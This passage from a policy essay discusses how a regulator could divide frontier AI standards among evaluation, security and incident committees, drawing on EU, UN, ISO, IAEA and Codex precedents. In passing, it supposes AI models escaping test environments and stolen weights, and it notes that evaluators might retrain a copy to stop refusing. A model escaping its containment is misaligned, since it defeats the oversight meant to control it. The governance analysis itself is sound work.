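| **Test environments** | What the model must be able to do in a test | How strong the containment must be | – | Who may handle the weights | |
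| **Weight protection** | | Which models need it | Where copies of the weights run | – | |
| **Incident reports** | What counts as a test for deception | | What counts as an escape | What counts as unauthorised access | – |

Twelve of the 20 cells contain a dependency. Suppose the evaluation committee takes tests and capability levels, the security committee takes test environments and weight protection, and the incident committee takes reports. Four dependencies then fall inside a committee, and eight become hand-offs between committees. Giving capability levels to a fourth committee, perhaps because they seem more political than technical, would increase the hand-offs to ten.

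The most useful cells to look for are pairs showing that two subjects depend on each other. For example, choosing a test requires knowing which abilities matter, and defining a capability level requires a test that can detect it. One committee should write both the tests and the levels because neither can be finished before the other.

Test environments are harder to place because they involve both testing and weight protection. Moving them to the evaluation committee would reduce the number of hand-offs from eight to seven, but some hand-offs are much harder to manage than others, so a difference of one shouldn't decide the matter. Security engineers know more about containment, which is a good reason to leave test environments with the security committee and give the evaluation committee a formal right to comment. The most important thing is that a committee is responsible for them.

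### Conway's argument

How the work is divided among committees may also shape the standards. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that an organisation that designs a system will produce a design whose structure copies the organisation's own communication structure. Conway worked with computers, but he used "system" to include laws and policies.

Conway considered a system of connected parts, each designed by a group. If two parts connect, the groups that designed them must have agreed how; otherwise they had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the connections between parts will therefore match a diagram of the communication between groups, except that parts designed by the same group shrink to a single point. Conway gave the example of a research organisation that assigned five people to write one compiler (a program that translates code for a computer) and three to write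 another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

Whoever sets up the groups therefore makes some of the design decisions before the groups start work. Conway wrote that no design group is "both organized and unbiased". If a regulator creates a security committee and an incident committee, it will get a security standard and an incident standard, even if a single standard on handling stolen weights would have worked better.

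The argument's weak step is the assumption that connected parts come from groups that reached an agreement. Standards can connect without one, as the mismatched definitions of harm in the European drafts show. Two pieces of software with incompatible interfaces will often fail when run together, but a conflict between two standards can go unnoticed for years. Conway conceded in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as meaningful negotiation, and suggested that one group almost never compromises its own design to suit another unless it has to. He later recalled that *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis.

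Researchers have since tested the idea on software. According to a summary on the website Softpanorama, a Harvard Business School team found strong evidence for it, as dispersed teams tended to make more modular products, whose parts depend less on one another. If standards committees showed a similar tendency, they would produce self-contained standards, which are easier to write and revise. But where the subjects depend on one another, a committee that avoids hand-offs will duplicate another committee's rule or leave a gap.

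That is an extrapolation from software, so a regulator can't use it to decide how many committees to have. It does support Conway's advice to organise a design effort around who needs to talk to whom. He added that the first design is almost never the best, so the organisation should be able to change. The UN later moved from separate groups to a single drafting group for automated driving, while the EU kept the working groups for its AI code and merged only their texts.

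### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is probably the closest precedent for dividing frontier AI rules among groups. The European AI Office, a part of the Commission, opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It set up four working groups:

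- Group 1 covered transparency and copyright.
- Group 2 covered identifying and assessing systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.
- Group 3 covered technical measures to reduce those risks.
- Group 4 covered governance measures to reduce them.

Group 2 handled most of the evaluation rules, group 3 security and group 4 incident reporting, so the three groups roughly matched the committees a frontier AI regulator might set up.

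Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the EU AI Act's Code of Practice. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. Participants commented in meetings and in writing rather than write it themselves, and the companies that develop the models also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objected that these companies made up only about 4% of the stakeholders although the Code was addressed to them.

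The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which appeared on 14 November, fits Conway's law. Its contents list follows the groups almost one for one, with separate parts on risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance. A developer planning its tests would have had to read both the risk assessment part, which covered collecting evidence about a model's risks, and the governance part, which covered assessment by independent experts.

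The second draft followed on 19 December. The groups still met separately, each on its own day, and transparency and copyright had separate days too. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs promised that all the parts would "fit together seamlessly" in later versions.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, combined the work of groups 2, 3 and 4 into one safety and security section with 16 commitments. It also included two commitments for all general-purpose models. The chairs dropped the detailed performance indicators they had planned, but they warned in the draft that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version.

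That version of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* came out on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May. All nine leaders of groups 2, 3 and 4 are credited on a single safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), while group 1 produced separate chapters on transparency and copyright. By then the AI Office had counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 responses to the drafts, according to a message reposted in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

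The drafters used several methods to keep the text consistent. Terms had the same meaning as in the AI Act unless the Code indicated otherwise, and the final safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has its own glossary. The chapter also puts requirements that depend on each other in one document. A developer must define risk tiers and describe the safety and security measures each tier would require. It must also consider serious incidents when it assesses a model, and what it learns from them can lead to a full new assessment. With three separate standards, each of these links would have been between different committees' documents.

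The merger was easier than it would be for most standards committees. The chairs controlled the wording and were working on one document. Committees that decide by consensus would have to persuade members to give up text they had already agreed. The Code is also voluntary, so a company that disliked the result could refuse to sign. The chairs said the new structure was meant to streamline the Code, which doesn't establish that the original division had caused the problems. Still, the drafts show that people who began with separate parts on assessment, mitigation and governance thought a single chapter worked better.

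### Automated driving at the UN

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes international rules for vehicles, took much longer to combine its groups' work. In June 2019 it adopted a framework document for automated driving. Guichard (2020), from the forum's secretariat, describes the document as a guide to the safety vision, priorities and timetable for the forum's groups. Four separate groups of experts each took one area of work: what an automated vehicle must do, how to validate that it does so, what data it must record, and cybersecurity together with software updates.

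To keep the boundaries between groups clear, the forum's officials used a common template for the terms of reference of several groups, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. They also left the objectives of an existing group on automated steering unchanged, and told the new requirements group to arrange its work so that the steering group's leaders could finish theirs.

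The requirements and validation groups worked closely from the start. By March 2020, the requirements group had held two full meetings, attended by more than 100 experts, back to back with the validation group's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Revised Framework document on automated/autonomous vehicles*. Their deadline was the first quarter of 2021 (Balcombe 2020), but their joint guidelines didn't reach the forum until June 2024, after experts from both groups had formed an Integration Group to combine their results. The records don't show how much of this delay came from dividing the work rather than from the difficulty of the task.

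Still, the two subjects were hard to separate. Under the framework document, an automated vehicle must not cause injuries or deaths in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars one second before impact. The requirement doesn't settle whether the car should have been able to stop. Whoever designs the test has to choose the distance, the speed and the child's path, and those choices determine how strict the requirement is. The same applies to a rule that no frontier model may give a novice serious help with a weapon.

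The forum then changed its approach. A November 2023 proposal called for legal texts by 2026, based on the results of the requirements and validation groups. In January 2024, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for an informal working group on Automated Driving Systems* (2024) set out plans for one group to draft those texts. Two years later, the forum's working party on automated vehicles approved a draft, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reported. The draft combined safety management, virtual, track and road tests, and monitoring after vehicles go into use.

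According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS informal group status report to GRVA* (2026), the drafting group accepted provisions on data recording only after January 2026, a few months before the final vote. An AI regulator could easily leave incident reporting just as late, because it tends to look like paperwork until an investigator needs missing records.

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted identical rules for self-driving cars in two votes, one under each of two international agreements with different members. Countries in the older agreement voted unanimously and will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under the other agreement, which does not provide for this. An official quoted in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules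 clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after the vote.

Existing rules also had to change. Expert groups checked them for provisions that would not suit automated vehicles, and by June 2026 had proposed 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A country that already has laws on cybersecurity or incident reporting should expect to do some of this work when it adds standards for frontier AI.

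The whole process took seven years. Vehicle makers could wait because countries already had rules for ordinary cars and could regulate automated ones nationally in the meantime. Fewer existing rules cover frontier AI, and several generations of models could appear before committees working at that pace produced anything binding. A regulator should therefore identify subjects that depend on each other before it appoints committees, while moving a subject from one committee to another is still easy.

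### What a scope document must state

Once the regulator has decided how to divide the work, each committee needs a scope document stating what it will write and what it will leave to others. The document should contain at least the six items below, which are filled in with example entries for an imaginary security committee.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Protection of model weights, test environments and connected systems, from the first training run until the developer deletes the weights |
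| Exclusions | Capability tests and levels, which belong to the evaluation committee; reporting deadlines and forms, which belong to the incident committee |
| Inputs | Draft capability levels from the evaluation committee by 1 March |
| Outputs | Security requirements for each level; definitions of "escape" and "unauthorised access" for the incident committee by 1 May |
| Owner of each shared issue | Containment during tests: the security committee, after consulting the evaluation committee. Classification of escapes as reportable incidents: the incident committee |
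| Deadline | Complete draft to the regulator by 1 September |

If a committee's instructions exclude a subject, they should name the committee that covers it. Otherwise two committees could both leave out test environments while following their instructions. Anything one committee needs from another should have a due date and preferably a fallback. For example, if the capability levels are late, the security committee might draft for a provisional three-level scale and adjust the wording afterwards. One committee should own each shared issue and write the text after hearing from the others, because joint owners can each wait for the other to begin.

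Someone should read all the scope documents side by side before any committee meets. Every input listed in one document should appear in another as an output, due by the date the receiving committee needs it. Anything one committee excludes should fall within another's subject, unless the regulator has deliberately left it out of the standards. A careful official without technical knowledge could do this check for three committees in an afternoon.

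A regulator can also check the division of work against the law. When the EU cites a harmonised standard, an annex will match each of the AI Act's requirements to clauses in the standard, according to the European Commission. A regulator could prepare such an annex at the beginning, with the clause numbers blank, and assign each legal requirement to a committee. It could then see which requirements no committee covers and put one committee in charge of any requirement assigned to two.

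The documents should also name who can move a subject from one committee to another. This could be a coordinating board that sits above the committees and controls scope, shared terms and timetable. If the committees need each other's permission to move a subject, a badly placed one will probably stay where it is.

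## Agreeing shared definitions, thresholds and hand-offs

Two committees can follow their scope documents and still mean different things by "deployment" or "level 3". Before drafting begins, the regulator should settle a vocabulary, a scale of capability levels, a common layout and a register of hand-offs for all the committees to use. Agreement is harder later, because a committee that has spent six months building clauses around its own definition will defend it.

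### A vocabulary with named owners

The vocabulary should list every term that more than one standard uses and give it one definition. It should also name an owner for each term, who can change the definition after consulting everyone else who uses it. Otherwise committees will copy definitions from one another and miss later changes, as probably happened with "harm" in the European drafts. A few entries might look like this:

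| Term | Sample definition | Owner | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Any use of a model outside testing, including use by the developer's own staff | Coordinating board | All three committees |
| Capability level | The step on the shared scale that a model has reached, provisionally or finally | Evaluation committee | Security, incident |
| Escape | A model's access to any system that its test environment should have blocked | Security committee | Evaluation, incident |
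| Theft of weights | The copying or removal of any part of a model's weights by someone without permission | Security committee | Incident |

If the statute already defines a term, the vocabulary should repeat that definition. If two committees can't agree on a definition, the coordinating board has to decide.

ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft guide for committees writing standards on how organisations manage themselves, contains some useful drafting habits. Writers should choose either "interested party" or "stakeholder", because a reader who sees both will wonder whether they differ. They should define a broad term first and build narrower ones from it, so that an "occupational health and safety policy" is a "policy" with a particular purpose. The guide also gives stock phrases fixed meanings. People must be able to use information that "shall be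 available", and if it "shall be available as evidence", it must also prove that the organisation met a requirement. A similar convention for AI standards would let an inspector tell which records a developer must produce as proof.

### One scale of capability levels

AI companies already have capability levels, but each company defines its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve company policies, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The table shows how four of them describe help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

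| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it |
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at severe scale |
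| Microsoft, High | Meaningfully help an expert with a novel threat, or someone with a scientific education with a known one |
| Microsoft, Critical | Meaningfully help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

Microsoft would probably rate a model Critical if it could guide someone with no scientific training through making a known chemical weapon. OpenAI might rate the same model only High, because its Critical level requires a highly dangerous novel threat, or a model that can carry out the whole process without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. In that case, a security committee's rules for "critical" models would protect Microsoft's weights but not OpenAI's.

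The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. A regulator should choose a fixed baseline like these. If it compared each new model with the best one already on the market, every model could add a little to the danger without any of them ever crossing a threshold.

Existing rules let developers set their own risk scales. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice goes further, requiring developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A regulator could apply the same conditions to a common scale. Requiring a tier that has not been reached is particularly useful because someone then has to write the rules for the next level before a model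 gets there.

A single scale also has to cover different dangers. The simplest rule is to set a model's overall level at its highest level for any danger, so a model at level 2 for biology and level 3 for hacking needs level 3 protection for its weights. The security committee will have to compare dangers anyway when it decides how much protection each model needs. It is better to make that comparison openly, even though specialists may object that nobody can say how much hacking ability is as bad as a given amount of help with a virus. Ziosi and colleagues likewise recommend consistent tiers that people can compare and relate to the likelihood and severity of harm.

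The evaluation committee should be responsible for the scale, but it should first ask the other committees how many steps they can use. If the security committee has only two sets of protections, only one of the five boundaries on a six-step scale will affect security. The regulator also needs a procedure for changing the scale after adoption.

### ISO's harmonised structure

ISO has spent more than a decade trying to make separately written standards fit together. Its management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, describe how an organisation should run part of its work, including who is responsible and how it checks the results. By 2012 there were many, and their different structures caused "some confusion and difficulties", according to an ISO announcement in Quality Digest, *New Format for Future ISO Management System Standards* (2012). A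 factory that followed three standards might find the rules on controlling documents placed and worded differently in each.

ISO responded with a template, now called the harmonised structure. Management system standards that set requirements must use the same clause numbers, clause titles, core text, terms and basic definitions. Munro lists the ten clauses, from scope, references and definitions through leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement. The template fixes about 30% of the text of each standard, according to *ISO 9001 evolution* (Malaterre, Berson and Kovalevsky, 2022). The template uses "XXX" as a placeholder for the subject, so "XXX policy" becomes "environmental policy" in one standard and "quality policy" in another.

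Each committee adds its own requirements, which must not contradict the common text. Under ISO (2021), drafts show the common text in blue and the committee's additions in black. A committee that wants to start a new standard must first explain whether it might overlap or conflict with existing ones. ISO's technical management board must approve this explanation before members vote on the project. All ISO members vote on changes to the common text.

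The rules on definitions have become stricter. In 2021 a committee could change a common definition if it justified the change in a report. Revisions of some of ISO's best-known standards in 2024 and 2025 then exposed problems with how committees handled such departures, and the board banned changes to clause titles, core terms and definitions. The exception is "risk", the word that divided Europe's AI drafters. A committee may choose whichever definition of risk suits its subject without filing a report, according to the Japanese Standards Association's translation of the current template, *MSSのための調和させる構造，及びその利用に関する手引* (2025). ISO's 2023 draft guide explains that some fields have used their own understanding of risk for many years.

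Committees can still depart from other parts of the common text if they document the departure. ISO's central secretariat can advise against a departure but can't refuse it, according to JSA's summary of the board's 2025 resolution. That may be acceptable for voluntary standards, but for binding ones the regulator or the coordinating board should have the power to refuse.

The template's most important shortcoming for AI is that ISO does not allow management system standards to contain test methods, product specifications or performance limits, and an evaluation standard consists largely of test methods and limits. ISO has therefore harmonised the parts of standards that frontier AI committees would probably find easiest to agree on.

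A template can even add an inconsistency. The European quality draft defines "performance" in two ways. One is ISO's common definition, a measurable result, and the other follows the AI Act. The drafters probably included both because they were working from two vocabularies.

A regulator could still borrow the common layout with little effort. Clause 4 of every standard could state when its duties begin, for example, and clause 8 could list what it takes from the other standards and what it gives them. An official checking the hand-offs would then read clause 8 in three documents. The case for this rests on ISO's reasoning and long use of the template, not on measurements of the work it has saved.

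### The register of hand-offs

The register should list every hand-off, give a time limit for each and state what happens if nothing arrives. Three entries might read:

| What passes | From | To | Time limit | If it does not arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's capability level | Evaluation | Security | One day after the test result | The developer protects the model as if it were one level higher |
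| The access that evaluators may have | Security | Evaluation | 14 days before the test | The evaluator records the restriction, and the test can't lower the model's level |
| News of an escape or theft | Incident | Evaluation and security | One day after the report | The regulator orders a new test |

The first hand-off is already common in company policies. METR found that when a model approaches a capability threshold, these policies prescribe stronger protection for its weights and more safeguards on its use. The second goes in the opposite direction, because security rules determine which systems evaluators can access and what they can do there. The third is needed because a model that escapes has shown an ability that its last test may have missed.

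The first two hand-offs can create a circular reference. A model's level determines how strong its test environment must be, but nobody knows the level until the model has been tested in that environment. The committees can break the circle by setting an assumed level for the first test environment, such as one level above the developer's previous model.

Someone has to keep the register up to date as the drafts change, because a committee can create a new hand-off with a single phrase. The secretary of the coordinating board could do this by searching each new draft for terms that belong to another committee.

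### Evaluators' access and the protection of weights

Evaluators want more access to a model than security engineers want to give them. An evaluator who can only type questions may see the model refuse to help with a weapon. If she can retrain a copy to stop refusing, she can find out what a thief could do with it. A security engineer sees every extra account or copy of the weights as another way in. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, eleven cover protecting the weights, but only seven cover methods for bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

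Strict limits on access can weaken security. If they cause a test to miss a dangerous ability, the model gets too low a level and its weights get too little protection.

The committees can resolve much of this conflict by setting separate rules for using a model's weights and for possessing them. An evaluator could retrain and run a copy of the model on the developer's servers without being able to take it away. The evaluation standard would list the access each test requires, and the security standard would set the conditions for that access, such as vetting the evaluators, logging their sessions and deleting the altered copy afterwards. If the developer refused any of the required access, the evaluator would have to say so in her report.

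Evaluators working inside the company, though, would depend on the developer's own tools, which might be badly configured or even rigged. Government testers may also need to use classified weapons information that they can't put on a company's servers. For a few tests, the security committee may therefore have to let the company send the weights to an equally secure government site.

The committees will have to write most of these rules themselves. Ziosi and colleagues consider external testing crucial for frontier AI but found that general risk-management standards rarely mention it. The proposal in Australia to give evaluators "employee-like access" doesn't make clear how much access they should get either, because a company's employees don't all have the same access.

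### Publishing incidents and hiding weaknesses

When a developer publishes how a model escaped, other developers can check their own test environments for the same flaw. Attackers can read the report too, and may find the flaw in those environments first. Keeping everything secret also has drawbacks. Australians, for example, can't judge the evidence behind the rapid review of the Medicare incident, because the government hasn't released it in full.

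Companies mostly decide how much to disclose. Ziosi and colleagues note that some companies' frameworks allow redactions to protect security or intellectual property, and they recommend clear rules on redaction. The two reasons deserve different treatment, because describing an unrepaired flaw could immediately help a thief, whereas a company can call almost any embarrassing detail intellectual property.

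An incident standard could require two reports. The developer would immediately send the full account to the regulator, which would warn any other developer likely to have the same flaw. A public summary would follow within, for example, 30 days, stating what happened, which model was involved and what harm resulted. The developer would publish the details left out of the summary after repairing the flaw, or after 180 days unless the regulator extended the secrecy in writing. The regulator needs the power to extend because some flaws take longer to repair. Requiring a written decision at least prevents details from staying secret just because everyone has forgotten about them.

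The evaluation committee needs the details of an escape to write a better test, but some of its members may work for the developer's competitors. The register should therefore name a few people on each committee who may read full reports and tell the other members what has to change in the standard, but not how the escape worked.

### How the IAEA reviews shared subjects

Nuclear power has a similar conflict between safety and security. When a fire alarm sounds, safety engineers want the doors to open so people can get out, but security staff want to be sure nobody set off the alarm to carry nuclear material out.

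The UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has separate committees for safety and security. Five committees review safety standards, on nuclear installations, radiation, transport, waste and emergencies, and a sixth, the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, reviews security guidance. The IAEA's *Management of the interfaces between nuclear and radiation safety and nuclear security*, a proposal for joint guidance, gives the agency's principle that safety measures and security measures should not compromise each other. The proposal listed all six committees as reviewers.

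The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) describes how an Interface Group decides which committees review a proposed publication. An official first writes a profile of the publication and suggests a lead committee. An internal coordination committee then checks the profile and recommends reviewers before the Interface Group decides. The chosen committees review the profile before drafting begins and later review the draft twice. If they disagree about the profile, their chairs settle the matter by e-mail or at their next meeting.

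Under the procedure, drafters who want to change the scope must consult the chairs of the reviewing committees and take a revised profile through the approval process again. A specialist checks the draft against the agency's safety glossary and its draft security glossary. Proposals for technical guidance on security don't go to the Interface Group. An AI regulator should be wary of copying that exemption, because many of the contradictions between the European AI drafts were in the details.

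A safety standard takes at least seven months to reach the drafting stage: one for the profile, half a month for internal review, three for the committees and two and a half for the commission above them. Security guidance doesn't need the commission's approval, so it takes at least four and a half months. A regulator with three committees could probably make the same decision in one meeting, when it reads the scope documents side by side.

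Reports from the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), an industry body, show that the system works imperfectly. In July, WNTI (2019) reported that the security committee was concerned about a large amount of safety and security work that "was not particularly coordinated". One agenda item was delayed because nobody from the agency's Office of Safety and Security Coordination was available. In November, WNTI (2019) reported that the same committee had cleared a safety guide on transporting radioactive material, the kind of text that security experts should see before publication. By 2025 the committee's members still wanted separate but coordinated frameworks and were proposing joint sessions with the safety committees, according to WNTI's *Chairs report IAEA NSGC 27*.

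An AI regulator can use the IAEA's basic method, which is to decide before drafting who must read each text and to have a security committee read what the safety committees write. But the IAEA's publications mainly guide governments, which decide how far to adopt them, so a contradiction between two publications doesn't immediately leave a company with two incompatible legal duties. Reactors also change much more slowly than AI models.

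### The stolen weights

The following hypothetical example shows what such a reader should look for. Three committees have each drafted a sensible rule:

- Under the evaluation standard, a model reaches level 3 when the evaluator signs her report, because she needs time to rule out errors.
- Under the security standard, the developer has 60 days from that date to install level 3 protection, because new equipment and access controls take time.
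- Under the incident standard, the developer must report a theft of weights within 72 hours if the model is at level 3, because the regulator doesn't want reports about harmless models.

Suppose a test result crosses the threshold for level 3 on day 0. The evaluator checks it and signs her report on day 30, so stronger protection is due on day 90. If somebody steals the weights on day 20, the model is still officially at level 2. The developer has broken no rule and doesn't have to tell anyone, even though it has known for 20 days that the model is probably dangerous.

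If the theft happened on day 40 instead, the developer would have to report it but would still not have broken the security standard. The incident standard also doesn't specify whether the level at the time of the theft or at the time of discovery counts, so it's unclear how the rules apply to a theft that happens on day 20 and is discovered on day 35. The rules also give the developer a reason to answer the evaluator's questions slowly, because if she signs on day 50, its deadline for stronger protection moves to day 110.

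No committee is likely to notice the problem by rereading its own draft, and no committee can repair it alone. The repair requires a change to each standard:

> **Evaluation:** If a test result crosses the threshold for a capability level, the model shall have that level provisionally from the day of the result. The evaluator shall inform the developer and the regulator on the same day.

> **Security:** Within 7 days after a provisional level is set, the developer shall stop making new copies of the weights, except copies for the evaluator, and shall withdraw access from everyone who does not need it. Two people shall approve each transfer.

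> **Incident:** A developer shall report any theft of a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of discovering it, whatever the model's capability level.

| Day | Event | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Test result crosses the threshold | No change | Provisional level 3 begins |
| 7 | – | No change | Interim controls due |
| 20 | Theft and discovery | No breach and no report | Interim controls in force; 72 hours begin |
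| 23 | – | No change | Report due |
| 30 | Evaluator signs her report | Level 3 begins | Level 3 confirmed |
| 90 | – | Full protection due | Full protection due |

The interim controls might prevent the theft, and the regulator can act if the developer has ignored them. A theft on day 3 would still happen before the controls took effect, but the developer would have to report it.

The provisional level would make the day 20 theft reportable even under the old incident rule. But the old rule still wouldn't cover a theft in the week before the test, when the model was just as dangerous but nobody had measured it. The incident committee also added a ninth hand-off to the eight in the earlier table of subjects when it limited reports to level 3 models. The new wording removes that hand-off. It also means the regulator will receive more reports about weaker models, but thefts of frontier weights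 should be rare enough for it to read every report.

### What the repair costs

Provisional findings will sometimes be wrong. Suppose evaluators make ten, each on a different model, and reverse two on day 30. Interim controls start on day 7, so each model has been under them for 23 days by then. Firms have had 2 × 23 = 46 model-days of unneeded controls, while the controls on the other eight models have given 8 × 23 = 184 model-days of needed protection.

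Interim controls are worthwhile if the expected harm they prevent exceeds their cost. Let *c* be the cost of one day of controls, *h* the harm from the theft of a level 3 model, and *d* the amount by which the controls reduce the chance of theft on any one day. The controls cost 230*c* for all ten models. If the theft of a lower-level model does no harm, they prevent 184*dh* of expected harm, so they are worthwhile if *dh* is greater than 230*c*/184, or 1.25*c*. The two false alarms in ten therefore raise the required daily benefit by only a quarter, from *c* to 1.25*c*. More generally, if evaluators reverse a share *r* of their findings, *dh* must be greater than *c*/(1 − *r*).

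Suppose the controls cost a firm $20,000 a day and a theft would do $1 billion of harm. The controls are worthwhile if they reduce the daily chance of theft by more than 1 in 50,000. Nobody knows the real figures, but the calculation shows what a firm that objects to the controls would have to dispute.

The firm might reply that $20,000 a day is far too low. If its researchers can't copy the weights, a training run or a release could slip by weeks, and customers may hear of a provisional finding that later turns out to be wrong. People may also avoid making such findings. An evaluator who knows that a result will immediately restrict her client may want to repeat the test before recording anything, and a developer may schedule the hardest test last. Either would delay day 0 and undo much of the repair. The evaluation standard should therefore fix the date of each test and require the evaluator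 to record the first result.

If evaluators reverse two findings in ten, the regulator should probably accept the 46 days of unneeded controls, mainly because a developer can lift the controls on day 30 if a finding was wrong, but nobody can get stolen weights back. The interim controls are also much lighter than full level 3 protection, and a careful developer may already use some of them. The regulator can reduce the 46 days by helping evaluators work faster. If they reversed the two findings on day 20, firms would bear 26 days of unneeded controls. If they reversed eight findings in ten, however, firms would bear 184 days on the original timetable, and the evaluation committee would need to find a more accurate test.

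## Settling disagreements and keeping a common timetable

Fixing the rules on stolen weights required changes to all three standards, and any of the committees could have refused. For example, the security committee might insist that firms need 30 days to set up interim controls, while the evaluation committee thinks even seven is too many. The regulator should decide how to settle such disputes before the first one arises, because a procedure created during a dispute will look like a favour to one side.

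### Five ways to resolve a conflict

The table compares five methods. The times are rough estimates for committees that meet monthly. Legitimacy here means how far the people who wrote the standards, and the firms that must follow them, accept the procedure as fair. If they don't, volunteers may stop attending meetings and firms may go to court.

| Method | Who decides | Likely time | Cost in legitimacy | How it fails |
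|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared members | The committees, after someone who sits on both explains the problem | Days to a month | Very low | The shared members are too busy, or each committee ignores them |
| Meetings of chairs | The chairs, if their committees agree | 1 to 6 weeks | Low | A committee rejects what its chair agreed |
| Coordinating board | The board | 2 to 8 weeks | Moderate, because generalists overrule specialists | The board splits the difference, or has too many disputes to hear |
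| Endorsement | The committee that owns the subject | 1 to 3 months | Low | The owner blocks the clause, or approves it without reading it |
| Central drafting group | A few drafters | Weeks for a clause, months for a standard | High if the group takes over late | The committees disown the text, or the drafters miss something a specialist would know |

Members shared by two committees usually notice a conflict first because they hear both discussions. They are good at clearing up misunderstandings, such as when the committees use "deployment" differently, but have no power to settle a real disagreement. Sharing members also takes a lot of people's time. If every pair of committees shares two members, three committees need six such people and five committees need twenty. Committees can also form a joint working group. The *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) record that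 the AI committee of ISO and IEC supported one with ISO's committee on conformity assessment, which covers how to check that a product or firm meets a standard.

Two chairs can settle a deadline by phone, and chairs at the IAEA use e-mail to resolve some disputes about who reviews a publication. But a chair can't commit a committee that works by consensus. If the security chair agrees to a seven-day deadline, she still has to persuade 19 colleagues who wanted 30 days. Chairs may also trade concessions without a technical reason, such as a longer deadline for one in exchange for looser logging rules for the other. They should write down what they agreed and why, and send it to both committees.

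A coordinating board can settle disagreements that the committees can't, but its members will know less about the subject. If one committee proposes 7 days and another proposes 30, a board in a hurry may choose 18 because it is about halfway between them. To discourage this, the regulator could require each committee to submit its full proposed text with evidence, and require the board to adopt one of the two texts or explain why neither would work.

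A central drafting group can produce consistent text quickly because a few people control one document. The EU's Code of Practice was drafted this way, and participants knew from the start that the chairs would write it. Taking a draft away from people who have worked on it for two years is much harder, as CEN and CENELEC found in 2025.

Endorsement suits a clause about one committee's subject that appears in another committee's standard. The international food standards system has detailed rules for it.

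### How the Codex committees endorse each other's text

A commission set up by two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, maintains the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards. Some of the commission's committees write standards for particular foods, while others handle subjects that concern all foods, such as additives, hygiene, labelling or methods of analysis.

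Suppose the committee for canned fruit wants to allow a colouring. Under the procedural manual of Codex Alimentarius, the process is as follows:

1. The fruit committee looks at the general standard for additives and, if it can, simply refers to it.
2. If a reference would not serve its purpose, the committee drafts its own provision and explains why.
3. It sends the provision to the Committee on Food Additives, preferably before the draft reaches step 5 of the eight that a Codex standard goes through.
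4. The Codex secretariat prepares a report for the additives committee. This gives the acceptable daily intake, the technological reason for using the colouring and the proposed maximum level, and notes whether the committee has endorsed the additive before.
5. The additives committee considers the technological case and the advice of a separate panel of safety experts. It then endorses the provision, amends it or declines to endorse it, and must clearly state its reason for declining.
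6. If the additives committee needs more information, it returns the section to the fruit committee. If it amends the provision, it informs the fruit committee.

Hygiene provisions follow much the same process. A food committee refers to the general provisions, and the Committee on Food Hygiene must endorse any exemption or addition. Methods of analysis go to a separate committee at step 4 so governments can comment early.

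These steps come from the manual's 28th edition. The current edition is Codex Alimentarius' *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026), and its published list of changes doesn't mention endorsement.

The procedure requires the committee that wants an exception to justify it. Food committees must submit their unusual provisions, so an additives specialist doesn't have to search every food standard for them. The general standard also remains the normal source of the rule, so a food standard that merely refers to it has no separate wording that could conflict with it.

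The manual also says that referral "should not be allowed to delay the progress of the standard". This stops a subject committee from blocking a draft by leaving it unread, but it also lets the draft advance before it is endorsed. The rules on endorsement don't specify how many days are allowed for a reply.

In practice, committees do send text back. Leprêtre (2026), in *Codex Alimentarius Committee on Methods of Analysis and Sampling*, reports that at its 45th session the methods committee endorsed methods for several food standards and returned questions to other committees. The work also continues after a standard is finished. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman, the commission's 49th session adopted amendments to the additives sections of food standards that resulted from "endorsement and alignment".

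Codex can work slowly because its texts don't bind a food company until a government puts them into law. They "can take several years to develop", according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*. An AI regulator would need the same exchange of text to take weeks.

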